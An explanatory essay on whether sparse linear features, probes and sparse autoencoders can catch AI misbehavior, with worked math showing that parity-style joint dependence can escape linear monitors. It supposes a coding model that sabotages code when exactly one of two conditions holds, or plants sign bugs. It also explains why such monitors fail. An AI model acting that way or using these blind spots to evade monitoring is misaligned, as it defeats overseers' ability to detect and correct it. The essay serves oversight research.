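# Computations that sparse linear features cannot expose, and what they mean for AI oversight

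## Sparse linear features and how they are used to watch a model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes from the numbers inside it. Training sets those numbers automatically, and the engineers who run it mostly cannot explain the result. Many interpretability tools assume that a network represents whatever it keeps track of as directions in its internal activity, with only a few in use at once. AI developers apply such tools to language models to catch misuse as it happens and to look for deception before release. The assumption holds well enough for the tools to find a great deal, but it may fail for behaviors that depend on several facts jointly, because no single direction would reveal them. A monitor could then report no problem in a model that is misbehaving.

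### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To compute these probabilities, it passes one vector per position through a stack of layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes the basic layer as $x \mapsto \sigma(Wx+b)$. The layer multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ of learned weights, adds a learned offset $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each coordinate. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of these layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus an offset. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, alternate these layers with attention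 layers, which carry information from one position to another.

An *activation* is the vector that a network holds at one layer for one position. Each layer in a transformer computes an update and adds it to a running vector, the *residual stream*, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. Monitors commonly take their input from the residual stream, often about halfway through the network.

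### The linear representation hypothesis

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents internally. Levine's example is grammatical number, such as the plural subject in "The keys on the table". Plurality is a *linear feature* if some weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation at the phrase's last token exceeds a threshold exactly when the subject is plural. Projecting the activation onto one direction is then enough to read the feature.

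The claim that networks generally work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic popularized it in 2022, and 447 new papers used the phrase in 2025 alone. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, is false for some models. Certain language models, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of evidence behind it but is, as Lee and colleagues complain, very hard to refute. They argue that a claim of linearity is definite only once its author has specified the model, the layer, the exact feature and the test data.

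In a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, how accurately a linear classifier can identify the stones depends on how they are labeled. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the network's activations to tell black stones from white ones, and reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 99 percent at the fourth layer when trained to tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's. The two tasks differ only by whose turn it is. A stone is white exactly when one of the statements "it belongs to the opponent" and "White is to move" is true and the other is false. The classifiers therefore scored poorly when the label, color, was a *parity* of two facts. A parity is whether an odd number of chosen bits are on, and for two bits it is also called XOR.

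Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims that people often run together. Linear *representation* means that the activation is a sum

$$x = \sum_i z_i a_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the vector that stands for it. Linear *accessibility* means that for each feature there is a vector $b_i$ whose inner product with $x$ returns $z_i$ up to a small error. Representation is about how features get into the activation, accessibility about getting them out again with a weighted sum. A network can have the first property and lack the second, because it may store more features than it has room for.

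### More directions than dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If each feature needed its own, a layer with thousands of coordinates could hold only thousands of features, far too few for a model that seems to represent millions of concepts. The *superposition* hypothesis is that networks use directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Many more of these are available, because the number of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially in $\varepsilon^2 d$, as Levine recalls. But since these directions overlap, active features affect the readings of others, which is called *interference*. Interference stays tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

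Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, their directions 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon seen from its center. When neighboring features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, the activation is $f_1 + f_2$, and projecting it onto $f_1$ gives $1 + \cos 72^\circ \approx 1.31$ instead of 1. This error is harmless because the projections onto both active features are 1.31 and those onto the other three are negative. When features 1 and 3 are on instead, which are 144 degrees apart, the projection onto each is only $1 + \cos 144^\circ \approx 0.19$, while the projection onto feature 2, which is off, is $2\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.62$. The sum $f_1 + f_3$ points exactly along $f_2$, so no algorithm given only the activation can distinguish this pair from a weak feature 2.

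Real layers have far more than two dimensions and do much better. How much better depends on how the features are read. Suppose $m$ features exist, at most $k$ of them are on at once, and every such combination has to be readable. If any algorithm is allowed, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice, a classical result from compressed sensing. If the features must be read linearly, Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with $k^2$. Up to constants, $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough and $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ are necessary. For a million features with 20 on at once, $k \log(m/k)$ is about 200 and $k^2 \log m$ is about 5,500.

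That is a worst-case bound. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for a given set of active features and randomly drawn directions, roughly $k \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear reading to work with high probability. So linear reading may well work on typical inputs but fail on a few unlucky combinations of features. This makes the result more useful for describing ordinary text than for guarding against rare bad behavior.

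### Two probes and a sparse autoencoder

A *linear probe* computes the score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to activations from labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

The *mean-difference probe* is a linear probe that skips the fitting. Its direction is

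$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

the average activation over examples with the property minus the average over examples without it. It is quick and needs little data, but whatever else happens to differ between the two sets goes into the direction as well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) gives this warning about finite contrastive data in general: other factors that co-occur with the target can contaminate the direction.

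Fitted and mean-difference probes can disagree even when the data are balanced. The following example adds numbers to the features "cat" and "happy", which Garg and colleagues use to make a related point. Suppose a cat in the text adds the vector $(1, 0)$ to the activation, and happiness adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the two occur independently, the mean-difference direction for "cat" is $(1, 0)$, and a happy text with no cat in it scores 0.6. The direction $(1, -0.75)$ scores that text 0 and still scores every cat text 1, and fitting can find this direction. The vector that a feature adds to the activation is therefore not always the best direction for detecting that feature.

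Both probes need labels, so somebody must already know what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs none. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train to rebuild activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using few at a time. Its encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d,$$

and training minimizes, on average over many activations,

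$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$. Each entry is the activity of one *latent*, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that latent's direction. The encoder determines which latents are active, and its ReLU sets the rest to exactly zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activity and adds up the results.

The first term of the loss is the squared length of the *reconstruction error*, $x - \hat{x}$, and minimizing it pushes the dictionary to account for everything in the activation. With only this term, an autoencoder that has more latents than dimensions could copy its input perfectly using meaningless directions. The second term adds up the activities of the latents. It penalizes every active latent, so most end up off, and without the first term all of them would. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the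 second term relative to the first. Designers also fix the length of the dictionary directions, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and scaling up $W_d$ to match. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero.

Latents come without labels, so researchers look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly, often with a language model's help, and describe what those inputs have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats such descriptions as hypotheses that still need testing. It also distinguishes "latent" from "feature", which is useful because an SAE may not recover the features that the network uses. Levine asks whether it does, or whether it only finds a coordinate system in which the network's activations are easier to describe. Existing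 theorems settle this when the active sets are sparse and well spread out, but features in real networks tend to occur together. Probes raise a similar doubt, because a direction can predict a property that the network never uses. Showing that the network uses a direction requires an *intervention*, such as overwriting that component of the activation with its value from another input and checking whether the output changes.

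### What developers do with the readings

Google DeepMind runs activation probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The main advantage of probes is their low cost. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic, whereas having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost. The probe scores the activations from one middle layer at every token of the prompt, then combines the scores into one number. The team recommends a cascade in which the probe alone decides cases where this number is very high or very low, and a language model judges only the cases in between.

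The plain linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, which dilutes the signal from one harmful passage in a long document. Kramár and colleagues therefore moved to designs that pass each activation through a small nonlinear network and then keep the highest-scoring stretch. As a result, some of the monitors closest to production are no longer purely linear.

Audits before release use a wider set of tools. Anthropic named SAE features among the practical tools of its alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a different tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes the activation at one token in words. An AI investigator used it to search transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. In one simulated emotional-support conversation, the readouts described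 a graded evaluation, although neither the model's outputs nor the prompts mentioned graders. In other transcripts, the model had made something up and, according to the readouts, represented it as made up. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns pointed to significant misalignment. Because the autoencoder produces prose rather than a list of latents, the limits of sparse linear features do not necessarily apply to it.

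Developers also *steer* a model by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs. Anthropic did this in 2024 with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model bring up the bridge in its answers. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in several open chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request; adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off. Results like these are among the better evidence that some directions play a causal role in the model's computation.

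### Three ways to miss a behavior

Audits now turn such readings into scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10, and a 1 means "the state is absent from the readouts". A 1 does not establish that the state is absent from the model, because sparse linear features can miss a behavior in three ways.

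1. The information is not linearly readable at the layer watched. The activation may determine it completely, yet no weighted sum recovers it. Stone color in the Othello network comes close to this.
2. The information is linearly readable but belongs to no latent. A probe with the right labels would find it, and the SAE's dictionary has no entry for it. Sharkey and colleagues mention refusal as an example: SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them.
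3. Each latent is visible, and only their combination matters. Imagine a coding model that sabotages its work when exactly one of two things is true: the client is a government agency, or the code will run unsupervised. Both facts have accurate latents. If the four combinations are equally common, sabotage happens half the time whether or not either latent is on. This is *joint dependence*, an outcome fixed by several features together although no one of them predicts it alone.

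The cases can overlap. The Othello network is an instance of case 1 for someone probing for stone color, but case 3 for someone who already has directions for "the opponent's stone" and "White to move" and can combine them with one line of logic to get the color. The case can also change between layers, because a network may compute a combination at one layer and store the result as its own direction at the next. The network more or less has to do this by the last layer, where next-token scores are a linear function of the activation, so whatever decides between two tokens is linearly readable. By then, though, the monitor can give hardly any warning before the output appears.

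The remedies differ too. Case 1 calls for another layer or a nonlinear probe, and case 2 for a better dictionary or for labels. In case 3 the overseer has all the latents but must guess which ones belong together. If the coding model sabotaged its work only when both facts held, each latent alone would raise the odds of sabotage, so an overseer with examples of sabotage could start from either one. If the rule were a parity, no single latent would change the odds, and the overseer would have to search through combinations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, which makes about 128 trillion pairs to check, not counting triples.

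## How a parity hides from a linear reader

Parity is the extreme case of joint dependence. Flipping any one of the relevant bits flips the answer, so someone who knows all but one may have only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. A linear probe or a list of latents may reveal a parity, depending on how often each bit is 1 and which layer the overseer reads.

### Definition and orthogonality

For bits $b_1, \dots, b_k$, each 0 or 1, the parity is $b_1 + \dots + b_k \bmod 2$. Proofs mostly use signs instead. Replace each bit by $x_i = (-1)^{b_i}$, which is $+1$ for a bit that is off and $-1$ for a bit that is on. The parity of a set $S$ of bits is then a product,

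$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i ,$$

and it equals $-1$ exactly when an odd number of the bits in $S$ are on, since minus signs cancel in pairs. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give both notations. In a *sparse parity*, only $k$ of $n$ bits matter, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, study these with uniform inputs, meaning that every string of $n$ bits is equally likely. Each bit is then a fair coin, independent of the others.

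In sign notation, the correlation between two parities is the average of their product. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. Suppose the true set is $S$ and someone guesses $T$. Any bit that belongs to both sets appears twice in the product $\chi_S \chi_T$ and drops out, because $x_i^2 = 1$. What remains are the bits in exactly one of the two sets, written $S \triangle T$. For independent bits the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

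$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S \chi_T] = \prod_{i \in S \triangle T} \mathbb{E}[x_i].$$

A fair bit has average sign 0, so the correlation is 0 whenever $T \neq S$, even if $T$ is a proper subset of $S$. As Barak and colleagues point out, a guess with all but one of the right bits scores no better than a guess with none. This is why finding unknown relevant bits can take so much computation.

The same formula shows that if either bit is not fair, at least one of them predicts the parity on its own. The coding model sabotages jobs that are either for a government or unsupervised, but not both. If 10 percent of jobs are of each kind, independently, the model sabotages 90 percent of government jobs and 10 percent of the rest, and either latent alone predicts sabotage. If half of all jobs are unsupervised and 10 percent are for governments, the government latent predicts nothing, but the unsupervised latent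 still predicts sabotage.

Standard theory assumes fair bits, but *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) stresses that real data may not fit this assumption. This helps with sparse autoencoders, because their latents are off most of the time. The parity of two independent, rarely active latents is nearly the same as "at least one is on", so anyone with labeled examples would notice both latents. The worrying cases are parities of properties that are each present about half the time. Stone color in the Othello network is close to this, since the turn alternates between Black and White.

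### Three fair bits, read directly

Take three fair bits and let $s$ be the number that are on. Their parity is odd when $s$ is 1 or 3. Suppose first that the activation is just the three bits.

Each bit is on half the time among odd inputs and half the time among even ones, so the two class means are equal and the mean-difference probe has no direction. Fitting a linear probe does not help either. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from activations, proves that the class means are equal if and only if no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss, including the logistic loss that researchers commonly use to fit probes. Equal means rule out a better predictor because replacing every activation with its class mean never raises a linear predictor's average loss when the loss is convex. After the replacement, the predictor receives the same input every time, so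 it cannot beat a constant. A logistic probe fitted to the three bits therefore ends up with zero weights.

Even so, a linear threshold that answers "odd" whenever at most one bit is on does better than chance. It is correct for $s = 1$ and $s = 2$, which make up six of the eight inputs, or 75 percent. The theorem still holds because it covers convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Training does not find this rule because the inputs the rule gets wrong, $s = 0$ and $s = 3$, are a third as common as the inputs it gets right but lie three times as far from the threshold at 1.5, so the two groups' effects on training cancel exactly.

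No linear threshold beats 75 percent. Fix the third bit, and the other two span a square whose odd corners face each other across a diagonal. No straight line separates them from the even corners, so any threshold makes at least one mistake on the square. The cube of eight inputs consists of two such squares, which makes at least two mistakes. O'Donnell and Tan's formula for the majority vote of three signs,

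$$\mathrm{MAJ}_3(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3,$$

leads to the same number. Majority has correlation $-\tfrac12$ with the parity, so it agrees with it 25 percent of the time, and its opposite agrees 75 percent of the time. For a parity of $k$ fair bits the best linear threshold reaches

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2^k}\binom{k-1}{\lfloor (k-1)/2 \rfloor},$$

which is about 62 percent for ten bits and keeps sinking toward 50.

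A probe can therefore score at chance even when the representation contains a good deal of information about the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to equalize the class means of chest X-ray embeddings from patients with and without a chest tube. An attacker who ignored the diagnosis then did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, tubes could still be detected from the embeddings. Splitting the data like this fully exposes a two-bit parity. Among government jobs, for example, the coding model sabotages exactly those that will be supervised. With three bits, splitting on one of them leaves a two-bit parity in each half, and an overseer has to know which properties to split on.

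### The same bits one layer later

Now let a network pass the bits through three hidden units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ and $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$. The parity is

$$h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3 .$$

As $s$ grows, this sum rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 once the second unit switches on, and rises again once the third does. Barak and colleagues use the same kind of zigzag in a proof that builds a parity of $k$ bits from $k$ ReLU units whose output weights mostly alternate in sign.

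| Bits on ($s$) | Share of inputs | Parity | $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ | Mean-difference score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | even | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | odd | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 | even | (2, 1, 0) | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | odd | (3, 2, 1) | −0.25 | 1 |

The average activation is $(1.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.25)$ over odd inputs and $(1.5,\ 0.75,\ 0)$ over even ones, so the mean-difference direction is $(0,\ -0.25,\ 0.25)$. Scores along this direction only separate inputs with at most one bit on from those with at least two, which is the 75 percent rule again. Fitting a linear probe gives the weights $(1, -2, 2)$, which classify every input correctly.

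The mean-difference probe gives $h_1$ zero weight, because that unit has the same average in both classes. The fitted probe needs $h_1$ to offset what the other two units contribute. A mean-difference probe can be only about 19 degrees from the fitted probe's direction and still misclassify a quarter of the inputs. An overseer who tried only that probe might wrongly conclude that the layer does not represent the parity linearly.

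A fitted linear probe that reads the parity perfectly shows that the parity is available at this layer, but not that the network uses it. The layer has four possible activations in three dimensions, and they do not lie in a common plane, so a linear probe can separate any group of them from the rest. It can detect "exactly two bits on" just as well as "odd".

A linear probe's failure does not imply a parity either. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that superposition can make linear probes fail even when the label depends on a single feature. A boundary that is flat in feature space can become curved in activation space. A nonlinear method that recovers the features then solves the problem, because the label is a simple function of them. With a parity, an overseer could recover every feature perfectly and still have to work out which ones to combine.

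### What a sparse dictionary makes of the hidden layer

Suppose researchers train a sparse autoencoder with three latents on this hidden layer, and keep the decoder's offset at zero. It can rebuild every activation exactly with at most one active latent. The dictionary directions then point along $(1,0,0)$, $(2,1,0)$ and $(3,2,1)$, and up to a rescaling of the directions to unit length, the activities are

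$$z_1 = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3, \qquad z_2 = h_2 - 2h_3, \qquad z_3 = h_3 .$$

The first latent is on when exactly one bit is on, the second when exactly two are, and the third when all three are. When no bit is on, the activation and all three latents are zero.

The sparsity penalty favors this dictionary. If all directions have length 1, the activities in an exact reconstruction must add up to at least the length of the activation, because no route between two points is shorter than a straight line. A single latent that points in the direction of the activation reaches this minimum. When three bits are on, its penalty is $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$, compared with $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ for a dictionary made of the three hidden units.

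This autoencoder does perfectly on the usual measures, with zero reconstruction error and a simple, correct description for each latent. But no single latent represents "odd", which is split between the latents for one and for three. Their sum, $z_1 + z_3$, equals the fitted probe, $h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3$, so a person who knew to add them could recover the parity. The split gets worse with more bits. For a parity of 20 bits, a dictionary of this kind would divide "odd" among ten latents.

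It is debatable whether the dictionary has made a mistake. A similar dispute arose over the LessWrong post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, which reported that sparse autoencoders learn combinations instead of the underlying features. After a reader criticized the post, its author conceded that the combinations were the true features in the first dataset. The hidden units in the three-bit network also respond only to the count, so the counts fairly describe what the layer holds, but an overseer looking for "odd" needs a different description.

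### Why a choice between two tokens cannot stay hidden

The strongest limit on this kind of hiding comes from the way language models produce their output. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of the next token $y$,

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(f \cdot g_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f \cdot g_{y'})},$$

where $f$ is the final activation and $g_y$ is a vector of learned weights for token $y$. For two tokens $A$ and $B$ the denominators are the same, so they cancel in the ratio:

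$$\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = f \cdot (g_A - g_B).$$

Token $A$ is more likely than token $B$ exactly when the projection of $f$ onto $g_A - g_B$ is positive. This direction is a linear probe that doesn't need to be fitted, because it is already in the model's weights. If a network answers a parity question with the word "odd" or "even", it must have turned the parity into a linear feature of $f$, however it computed the parity.

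*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) notes, however, that GPT-2 and some other models normalize the final activation before computing the scores. Normalization rescales each activation by a factor that depends on the activation itself, so the log ratio is exactly linear only in the normalized vector. A monitor for these models therefore has to read the normalized vector.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, with a small nonlinear network as its output stage in place of a linear one. The output stage got about 95 percent of the held-out problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20 percent. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. So a network may learn a linearly readable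 solution even when its output stage doesn't require one, but it can also do well without one if later computation is nonlinear. In an ordinary transformer, nonlinear computation follows every layer except the last.

Saurez and colleagues are more hopeful. Attention also copies information between positions through linear maps, and they call transformers "interpretable by design". But their theorem covers only features that some linear map can decode, and the question here is whether any linear map can decode a parity. They also concede that features that act through nonlinear gating, such as attention's selection of positions to copy from, may not follow the rule.

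Most successful probes read layers before the last one. Lee and colleagues observe that theorists have established linearity only for the final layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes for refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and similar properties worked best at layer 15. They consider the reason an open problem. The theorems and the experiments are compatible because the guarantee covers the choice of the next token, not whether a broader property is still readable at that point.

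### What the last-layer argument leaves open

A monitor that reads a middle layer is not guaranteed to find what determines the model's next token. In *Jump to Conclusions*, linear maps from early layers of GPT-2 predicted the model's eventual top token 28 to 45 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the combination that determines the token may not yet exist as a direction.

The guarantee also covers only the model's current choice. Suppose an auditor tests the coding model on supervised jobs for private clients. Neither condition for sabotage holds, so the model writes honest code, and the last layer correctly shows that it is about to. The rule that would make it sabotage other jobs is in the weights, and these activations need not reflect it.

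A linear reader may be able to predict what a misbehaving model will write without detecting the misbehavior. In a program, the correct comparison might be "<" in a loop that counts up and ">" in a loop that counts down, and a model could plant a bug by picking the wrong sign. A linear reader can tell from the last layer which sign the model will write, but whether that sign is a bug is a parity of the sign and the loop's direction. If both directions are equally common and bugs are equally likely in either, knowing the sign doesn't help predict whether there is a bug.

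Harm can also depend on several tokens together. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) shows that a reader that predicts each token of a text separately misses how the tokens depend on each other. Suppose two tokens are each "A" or "B" with even odds but always match. Correct separate predictions give each of the four possible pairs a probability of 25 percent, although "AB" and "BA" never occur. A monitor that scores positions one at a time has the same problem. If a program is unsafe when exactly one of two settings, hundreds of lines apart, is switched on, the monitor can read each setting perfectly as the model writes it and still have no signal that the combination is unsafe.

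## Why averages over data cannot find an unknown parity, and what can

Suppose an overseer has accurate readings of 1,000 on-off features for many coding jobs, and a label for whether the model sabotaged each job. Sabotage is a parity of three of the features, but the overseer does not know which three. The overseer cannot find the three one at a time, because a partly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. Learning theory gives a minimum amount of work for any method that uses only averages over the data. This minimum grows quickly with the number of features in the parity, but it holds only under certain conditions, and other methods avoid it.

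### The statistical query model

Michael Kearns introduced *statistical queries* in the 1990s as a way to design learning algorithms that tolerate mislabeled data. The learner never sees an individual example. It chooses a tolerance $\tau$ and a function $q(x, y)$ with values between −1 and 1, where $x$ is the input and $y = \pm 1$ is the label. It then receives some number within $\tau$ of the average $\mathbb{E}[q(x,y)]$, possibly the least helpful one. The learner can use such queries to estimate how often the model sabotages government jobs, or how strongly the label correlates with any formula the learner can write down.

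The tolerance represents sampling error. An average over $m$ examples is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $\tau = 0.01$ corresponds to roughly 10,000 examples. A tolerance that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits would require exponentially many examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares requesting such a tolerance to asking for an exact coincidence hidden in the data.

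Averages still work when some labels are wrong. If a random 10 percent of the labels are wrong, every correlation with the label shrinks to 80 percent of its true value, and a learner who knows the error rate can recover the true value by dividing by 0.8. Kearns proved more generally that whatever a learner can learn efficiently from statistical queries, it can also learn efficiently from examples with random label errors. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the proof.

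### How many queries a parity takes

Let the $n$ features be independent fair bits, written as signs, and let the label be $y = \chi_S(x)$ for an unknown set $S$ of $k$ features. Since $y$ has only two values, any query splits into two parts,

$$q(x,y) = a(x) + y\,g(x), \qquad a(x) = \frac{q(x,1) + q(x,-1)}{2}, \quad g(x) = \frac{q(x,1) - q(x,-1)}{2}.$$

Reyzin credits Bshouty and Feldman with this kind of decomposition. The average of $a$ does not involve the label, so it carries no information about $S$. The learner can find out about $S$ only from $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$, the correlation between the label and a function $g$ that also has values between −1 and 1.

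Every function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, so write $g = \sum_T \hat g(T)\,\chi_T$, with one weight $\hat g(T)$ for each set $T$ of features. Different parities are uncorrelated, which leaves only one term of the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)] = \hat g(S).$$

The true answer therefore depends only on the weight that $g$ happens to give the right set, and $g$ cannot give much weight to many sets at once. Squaring the sum and averaging removes all the cross terms, and what remains is Parseval's identity,

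$$\sum_T \hat g(T)^2 = \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2] \le 1.$$

If $N$ sets each had a weight larger than $\tau$ in absolute value, the sum would exceed $N\tau^2$. So $N$ is less than $1/\tau^2$. For every other set, $\mathbb{E}[a]$ is an acceptable answer to the query, and it is the same answer whichever of those sets is the right one. One query therefore rules out fewer than $1/\tau^2$ candidates. Since there are $\binom{n}{k}$ candidates, the learner needs about

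$$\binom{n}{k}\,\tau^2$$

queries. For 1,000 features and a tolerance of 0.01, the numbers are as follows.

| Features in the parity ($k$) | Candidate sets | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 50 |
| 3 | 166 million | 16,600 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 4.1 million |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 825 million |

The obvious method is to test each candidate set with its own query. By the bound, no other choice of queries can reduce the number needed by more than a factor of 10,000. If the three features are a random triple, the chance that any of 1,000 queries detects it is at most 6 percent.

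Blum, Furst, Jackson, Kearns, Mansour and Rudich proved the general version of this result in 1994. They measure a class of functions by its *statistical query dimension*, which Reyzin defines as the largest $d$ such that the class contains $d$ functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most $1/d$ in size. A learner with tolerance $\tau$ needs at least $(d\tau^2 - 1)/2$ queries to reach a correlation of $\tau$ with the label. The class of all parities of $n$ bits has dimension $2^n$. For parities of exactly $k$ bits the dimension is $\binom{n}{k}$, as Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) note in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*. For three features out of 1,000, the general formula gives about 8,300 queries. This is half the figure in the table because Szörényi's short proof, which Reyzin presents, bounds positive and negative correlations separately, while for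 exact parities Parseval's identity covers both at once.

According to Barak and colleagues, a learner of sparse parities needs on the order of $n^k$ queries under constant noise, although only about $k \log n$ examples contain enough information to identify the set. Suppose the label is the parity of three features out of 1,000. A wrong triple agrees with the label on half of all jobs, so it matches the labels on all 40 of a random sample with probability $2^{-40}$. There are 166 million triples, so the chance that any wrong one matches all 40 is about 1 in 7,000. Forty correctly labeled jobs therefore almost always determine the answer. A learner restricted to averages cannot use this information, because it doesn't see which label went with which job.

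The bound also applies to any class of rules that includes the parities, because such a class has at least their dimension. Reyzin shows how a decision tree with seven nodes computes a parity of three bits. An overseer who allows for arbitrary small decision trees therefore faces at least as hard a search as one who looks only for such parities.

### Which interpretability tools the bound covers

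These theorems are about learning algorithms, so applying them to interpretability tools is an inference, though a small one for tools that only compute averages. A mean-difference probe on the 1,000 features computes one average per feature and class, and ranking latents by their correlation with a label takes one query per latent. For a parity of three fair features, all of these correlations are zero. Ranking all pairs of features takes 499,500 queries, well over the 16,600 in the table, but still fails to find the parity because no pair correlates with a parity of three. The bound is only the minimum number of queries needed, so a badly chosen set can exceed it by any amount and still fail.

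Probes trained by gradient descent face a similar limit. *Provable limitations of deep learning*, a 2018 paper on parities, observes that gradient-based algorithms with approximate access to the gradient are a kind of statistical query algorithm, since each coordinate is an average over examples. Singh and colleagues show that if a two-layer network's initial units are too few or too similar for the accuracy of the gradient, the approximate gradient can be zero in every coordinate for two different parities, so an optimizer that moves only on nonzero feedback stays where it is. But Zhao stresses that ordinary training computes gradients on small batches and so has some access to individual examples. The theorems apply most cleanly to gradients averaged over the whole distribution.

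Training a nonlinear probe with 10,000 parameters for 1,000 steps computes 10 million averages, each of which counts as a query. This is more than the minimum for a parity of four features, so the bound does not rule out success there, but it does rule out success for five features at a tolerance of 0.01. Experiments have addressed the separate question of how long gradient descent actually takes on such problems.

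A computer can also calculate 16,600 averages quickly. An ordinary laptop can test all 166 million triples against a few hundred jobs, even if some of the labels are wrong. With three features out of 1,000, the bound is mainly an obstacle for people who rank features and look at the top of the list. Exhaustive search becomes impractical at larger scales. The 16 million latents in GPT-4's sparse autoencoder form about $7 \times 10^{20}$ triples, and if the latents were fair bits, finding one triple would take at least $7 \times 10^{16}$ queries.

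The most important exception is when queries can use what the model has already computed. The proof assumes that whoever designs the queries has no information about $S$, but a model that acts on the parity has this information in its weights. Once a layer represents the parity of the three features as a single direction, a query about that direction is a query about $\chi_S$, and one average finds it. The bound still applies to an overseer who reads the features before the model combines them, or who has only the features and a record of the model's behavior.

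Tracing a computation through the weights and reading individual transcripts don't rely on averages. Interventions don't either, and they are by far the most effective of the three for parities.

### Solving for the parity from individual examples

A learner who may look at individual examples can find a parity with school algebra. Let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is on, let $b$ be 1 if the model sabotaged the job, and let the unknown $c_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ belongs to the parity. Each job then gives one linear equation,

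$$c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + \dots + c_n z_n = b \pmod 2 .$$

Take three features and three jobs. In the first job, features 1 and 2 are on and the model sabotages the code, so $c_1 + c_2 = 1$. In the second, features 2 and 3 are on and the code is honest, so $c_2 + c_3 = 0$. In the third, only feature 2 is on and the model sabotages the code again, so $c_2 = 1$. So $c_3 = 1$ and $c_1 = 0$, and the parity is over features 2 and 3.

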